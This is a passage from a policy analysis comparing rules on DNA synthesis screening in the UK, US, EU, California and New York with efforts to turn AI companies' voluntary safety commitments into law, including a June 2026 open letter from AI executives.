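The benefits depend on how likely an attack is, an unknown that HHS would also have faced under the 2023 bill. If attacks are much rarer than the model assumes, the ranking could reverse, because a mandate presumably also costs the most. RAND reports that the benefits exceed the costs even under conservative assumptions. However, Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, commissioned the study, and the results are sensitive to how well screening works and how much a research delay costs.

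The costs are uncertain too. A net benefit of €4.6 billion and a ratio of six to one imply costs of €0.8 billion to €0.9 billion a year, roughly equal to the whole EU market for synthetic DNA. Much of that cost could be lost research rather than spending by providers. RAND also thinks its compliance estimates are probably too high. It assumes that investigating each flagged order costs €100, while some companies report paying about $20 for a customer check.

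### California and New York

California started with its public universities. An existing law, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), requires the California State University to develop guidance on buying DNA from providers that take steps to prevent misuse. It asks the University of California to do the same but does not require it. The law places no requirements on the companies that sell the DNA.

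The final text of California's Assembly Bill 1864, in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), requires DNA synthesis providers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow the 2024 federal screening framework and to post a public statement that they do. It applies to anyone who produces in California or sells or delivers to a customer there. A California provider therefore has to comply even when its customer is in Japan, which the US Senate bill would not require. The Assembly approved the final version by 77 votes to 0.

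The legislators made the framework binding by requiring California companies to do whatever it says they "should" do, while anything it "encouraged" remains optional. A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each day of violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027, but parts of the framework due to start on or after 13 October 2026 won't bind anyone in California until a year after that date.

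California's law adopts the September 2024 version of the federal framework, and later versions won't apply unless the legislature amends the law. This protects California from a president who wants weaker screening. But the White House replaced the framework five weeks after the governor signed the bill, so a provider with both Californian and federally funded customers will have to meet two standards. The law also relies on companies to attest to their own compliance, without audits or test orders. NIST's checks are meant to fix that weakness at the federal level.

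Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, argues in The Scientist that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. The two standards already give some support to his concern about administration. He is right that buyers could avoid the rules, since someone turned away by a Californian provider could have a company elsewhere deliver DNA to Nevada. Still, a provider that wants Californian customers has to build a screening system, and may find it simplest to use it for everyone.

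New York's bill would leave more to regulators. The New York State Assembly's *Bioterrorism prevention act* (2025) would require providers and equipment makers to follow rules written by the state health department. According to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3283*, these would include identifying potentially dangerous sequences and keeping records. The Assembly passed the bill on 23 March 2026. The Senate's version reached the Senate calendar in May, and FastDemocracy's *S 9279* (2026) lists no action after 20 May. If the Senate doesn't act before the two-year session ends this month, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

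### One order under different rules

The table covers a hypothetical order by a privately funded start-up for a 300-nucleotide sequence of concern, from a provider with no federally funded customers. For each set of rules, it places both companies where those rules apply, and it treats each American bill as if it had become law.

| Rules | What the provider must check | Consequence of not checking |
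|---|---|---|
| UK guidance (voluntary) | Nothing by law, but it should check the customer, sequence and intended use | None under the guidance |
| NSTM-6 (being phased in) | Nothing | None |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 (lapsed) | The sequence, if it exceeds the threshold HHS sets; the customer, if HHS requires it | Civil penalty of up to $500,000 for a company |
| S. 3741 (in committee) | The sequence, if it is on the federal list, and the customer's identity and legitimacy | Up to $750,000 for a company, and possible loss of certification |
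| EU proposal (not yet law) | The sequence and the customer, in RAND's design | Penalties from national authorities, in RAND's design |
| California's AB 1864 (from January 2027) | The sequence and the customer, under the 2024 federal framework | Up to $5,000 a day |

In Britain, the start-up faces the greatest legal risk. If the sequence codes for a toxin listed in Schedule 5, the start-up's staff could go to prison for keeping it without notifying the Home Office. A short fragment of a listed virus might not meet the legal definition, in which case they wouldn't have to notify the Home Office. In either case, the authorities may never learn about the order if the provider doesn't screen it.

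Under NSTM-6, the start-up can buy from this provider without being checked. If it later won a federal life sciences grant covered by the policy, it could lose the grant for ordering the same DNA in the same way.

S. 3741 would require the check, but it would not require a provider that refused the order to tell anyone, and the start-up could try another company. The 2024 framework includes reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, so California's law makes that a duty as well. For a single missed order, California's daily penalty would probably be small beside the federal bill's $750,000, but a provider that went a full year without screening could owe about $1.8 million.

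## What does the case show about turning voluntary AI safety commitments into law?

Synthesis screening comes up in AI policy in two ways. Some people want it as a safeguard, because someone who designs a pathogen with an AI model's help still needs DNA, and a provider can refuse to sell it. Others see the history of screening as a guide to regulating AI companies, which also started by making voluntary promises. The safeguard argument has more famous supporters but reveals little about how to regulate AI developers. The history is more informative, though it doesn't support every lesson people draw from it.

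### The June 2026 open letter

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommended mandatory screening because anyone who designs a pathogen on a computer needs synthetic DNA to make it. President Biden included screening in his AI order that October, which became a drawback when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hopkins notes that the revocation called the 2024 framework's standing into question, though the new administration also wanted screening. According to Epstein and colleagues, federal agencies had not yet produced the testing methods that the order assigned to them.

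The best-known appeal for a mandate is an open letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates to 3 June 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organize the letter, published the text and signatures as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, as did Esvelt and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*.

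They called on legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the machines that make it. They also want providers to record orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening, even if each sequence looked harmless alone. They wrote that Congress should act this session and that states should consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines. California did roughly that in September, but Congress has not acted.

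The letter makes cautious claims about AI, describing the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" and adding that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This probably made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign. It might also protect screening the next time a president discards a predecessor's AI policy.

*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the letter as a warning about the executives' own technology, and three weeks later the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter to the White House science office that quoted it. But the AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry. A screening law would cost their companies almost nothing and would make their products less dangerous. Signing is decent evidence that they take the biological risk seriously,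 but it doesn't show much about whether they would accept binding rules on their own models. Christine Wormuth, who runs NTI and also signed, warns against relying on screening alone and wants other defenses too, such as managed access to risky tools.

### Who uses screening as a model for AI?

Few people have compared DNA synthesis screening with AI safety commitments in detail. The clearest example is *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, a submission to the White House by Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025). They discuss the voluntary measures of AI companies and DNA providers together, and argue that neither can replace federal guidance because the current system penalizes firms that invest in safety.

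The proposed remedy for AI is voluntary certification rather than a mandate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would write biosecurity standards for AI models, and NIST would accredit outside evaluators to certify companies that meet them. Certified companies would be better protected if sued over a biological attack.

*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a blog post, suggests that when any industry's voluntary guidelines fall short, the industry can write down what its members already agree on, and government can then enforce those points.

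Other works discuss AI governance and DNA synthesis screening together without using one to solve the other's problems. Harvard's Belfer Center criticizes AI governance for depending on voluntary restraint, and criticizes American screening rules for not binding all private providers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding verification regime for either DNA synthesis or access to AI models. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary commitments by developers of biological AI models "cannot stand alone". The proposal most like customer screening, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), would require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check who their customers are, but it draws its lessons from banking rather than DNA synthesis.

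### Voluntary rules as a first draft

The history is good evidence that voluntary rules supply the wording of later ones. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium announced its screening protocol on 19 November 2009, and HHS published similar draft guidance eight days later. Epstein and colleagues also trace the term "bona fide", used for legitimate customers, from the consortium's 2017 protocol to the 2023 federal guidance. Seven companies had hoped for this kind of influence when they formed an earlier consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for sensible regulation and avoid more laws like the smallpox ban.

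It's less clear that voluntary practice supplies methods that work. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London, which showed that some providers weren't screening properly. The systematic tests that Epstein and colleagues describe began only in 2024, so for more than a decade the government recommended methods that nobody had tested thoroughly.

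*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) expected AI companies' voluntary schemes to play a similar part. They would probably be insufficient alone, but they would help build what formal regulation needs. These schemes give legislators less to copy, though. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI companies define the risks, choose the tests and revise their commitments unilaterally. It cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which found that company policies have no common threshold for a dangerous capability. A legislature can require each company to publish its policy, but it has no shared standard to write into law.

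### Funding conditions are slow as well as partial

In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended tying research money to screening. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research center, argued that this would give providers a strong incentive to screen, since grantees made up so much of the market. The first funding condition was due to start on 26 April 2025, and President Trump ordered its replacement nine days later. This supposedly easy halfway step toward a legal mandate has taken two decades, and NSTM-6 is still being phased in.

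*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American human pathogen research has no federal funding, so conditions on federal funding don't reach it. But Epstein and colleagues expect that a requirement from the National Institutes of Health alone would bring almost all DNA synthesis companies up to its standard, because the agency pays for so much research.

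The government has less of this leverage over AI. It buys AI services but pays for far less than three-quarters of their use, so a purchasing rule would presumably change developers' behavior less, though the DNA case can't test this.

### Why industry support hasn't been enough

Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Most are reports, letters, executive orders and bills. The only statute in Hopkins's table is a 2022 California law on university purchasing. Companies have cooperated for two decades, but this hasn't led to a federal mandate. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank IFP, argues that promoting voluntary measures over that time has not made screening widespread or effective enough.

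One reason may be that companies can support a mandate but disagree about what it should require. Beal and Alexanian (2025) explain in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* why a provider that already screens might oppose strict enforcement. If the government hasn't specified which sequences are dangerous, the provider has to either screen cautiously and lose legitimate customers or screen permissively and risk fines.

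Companies can also support a law in one place and oppose it in another. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required providers to get certified or pay up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed it, partly because it wanted federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. The bill failed, and more than five years later there is still no federal law.

Hopkins and colleagues want Congress to override a narrow set of state AI laws, including those on biosecurity. The Maryland case suggests that Congress should do this only in the same bill that creates the federal rule that replaces them.

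### Testing and revision

The arguments for an independent tester are strong, but a tester also needs an agreed standard. When Esvelt's group published its test results, the industry consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened correctly. Because the two sides had not agreed on a standard beforehand, each could keep insisting it was right.

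To get around this problem, Beal and Alexanian propose that an industry-led group sort sequences into those that providers should flag, those they can ignore and those in dispute. Regulators would enforce the rules only where there was agreement.

For *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.1 million sequences through four screening tools, which agreed on 80.5% of them. Agreement fell to 52.8% for sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. Many of the rest were too poorly understood to classify, and the tools actively disagreed about only 4.4% of the full set. Experts then wrote common criteria and applied them to the test set, which cut the number of disputed sequences from regulated viruses by 44.3%.

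So regulators don't have to wait until scientists agree about every sequence. But screening tools can agree and still be wrong, as Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge, and the Microsoft-led test found that the tools shared a weakness in detecting AI-redesigned proteins. Beal and Alexanian want industry to lead partly because companies can reduce their own work by identifying harmless sequences. That incentive might also lead companies to clear too many, so it seems essential that security officials review the results, as Beal and Alexanian propose.

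AI governance has a similar problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that some proposed controls on running AI models are meaningful only with a trusted outside verifier, which pure self-regulation doesn't provide. It also matters who picks the verifier. Hopkins and colleagues object to SB 813, a California proposal, because AI companies could choose the least demanding certifier.

Voluntary guidance should have been easy to update, but revision was slow. HHS promised regular reviews in 2010. A review began in 2018 and stalled, another began in 2020, and the new guidance came out in 2023. California's screening law is hard to update because only the legislature can change it. Reviews at least every two years, as in the Senate bill, look better than either approach, provided that Congress funds the staff to do them.

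### Would a mandate entrench large companies?

The objection that a mandate would favor large DNA companies over small rivals has a parallel in AI. Hopkins and colleagues note that the biological tests large AI developers run may cost too much for start-ups and academics.

Rachel Hovde and Scott Weathers of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Anemone Franz, a fellow at AEI, answered the objection in a January 2026 report. All three favor a mandate. They argue that screening costs have little effect on which companies succeed in this market. About four companies control much of the bulk business, mainly because of economies of scale. Dozens of smaller firms make long or difficult sequences, and screening is a small part of the production cost. Free screening software is available, and many companies already have to screen for federally funded customers.

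This is convincing for specialist firms, but less so for a small company selling short, cheap DNA, which would still need expert reviewers even with free software. Epstein and colleagues report that companies and researchers told HHS in 2020 that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of short sequences, because synthesis had become cheaper and expert reviewers had not.

The report's best evidence comes from its interviews, in which nearly all the providers and scientists said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. A clear standard would reduce that burden, perhaps most for small firms without lawyers. The report suggests letting start-ups submit "lightweight documentation" of the checks they already make. That would save them money, but it would bring back self-reporting for the companies that regulators know least about.

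### Where the comparison breaks down

A DNA provider sees each order before making anything and can refuse it. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers is in a somewhat similar position, because it can monitor requests and block users. But if it releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. Benchtop synthesizers raise a milder version of this problem, because a manufacturer can withhold updates or special reagents from an owner it suspects of misuse, while a developer can't recall copied weights.

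AI models are also general-purpose. A gene for a toxin has few uses, but a question about growing viruses could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Checking the customers of companies that provide computing power would restore a physical checkpoint, but according to the 2023 proposal itself, it wouldn't catch every model that malicious actors develop or use.

Two other differences between DNA synthesis and AI are smaller than they seem. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 known DNA synthesis providers worldwide, few of them with publicly identifiable screening, so the industry is larger and harder to supervise than people sometimes suggest. Far fewer companies train the most advanced AI models. DNA screening also began without an agreed list of dangerous sequences, so the lack of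 agreed thresholds in AI isn't a reason to do nothing.

Those who still find the comparison useful rely on similarities between the industries, not the products. Hopkins and colleagues cite competition that puts careful companies at a disadvantage, and the 2026 blog post argues that governments can enforce what an industry already agrees on. Neither argument requires a physical product. Both apply well to rules about how AI companies test their models and report problems, but they are of little use for a model whose weights are already public.

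### Why have states regulated AI companies first?

Three states have turned AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53 has required companies since January 2026 to publish their frameworks and to report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties in January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) adds that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

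Much of AI regulation's apparent lead over DNA synthesis regulation comes from comparing state AI laws with the lack of a federal screening law. DNA companies adopted voluntary rules more than a decade before AI companies did, and still no federal statute requires them to screen. But the Belfer Center points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for frontier AI either, and California has now passed both a screening law and an AI law.

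The rest of the explanation is inference. A duty to publish a framework is fairly easy to legislate, because each company writes its own and the state doesn't have to define what is dangerous. California's screening law was similarly easy, since it borrowed a federal document and relies on companies to attest to their compliance. Bills that required more from the state have struggled. Maryland's certification scheme failed, and New York's screening bill, which would have the health department write rules, hasn't passed the state Senate. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, also sponsored the RAISE Act, so the bill is unlikely to have stalled for lack of a capable sponsor.

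The AI laws also affect fewer companies. New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the complaint about burdening start-ups. A screening law can't exempt small providers, because an attacker would order from one of them. Greater public interest in AI may have helped too, though this evidence doesn't show how much.

If ease of drafting is the main reason, most of the AI laws have postponed agreeing on a standard and paying someone independent to test against it, the problem that has slowed DNA screening. Illinois will have to address this problem when its audits begin in 2028.
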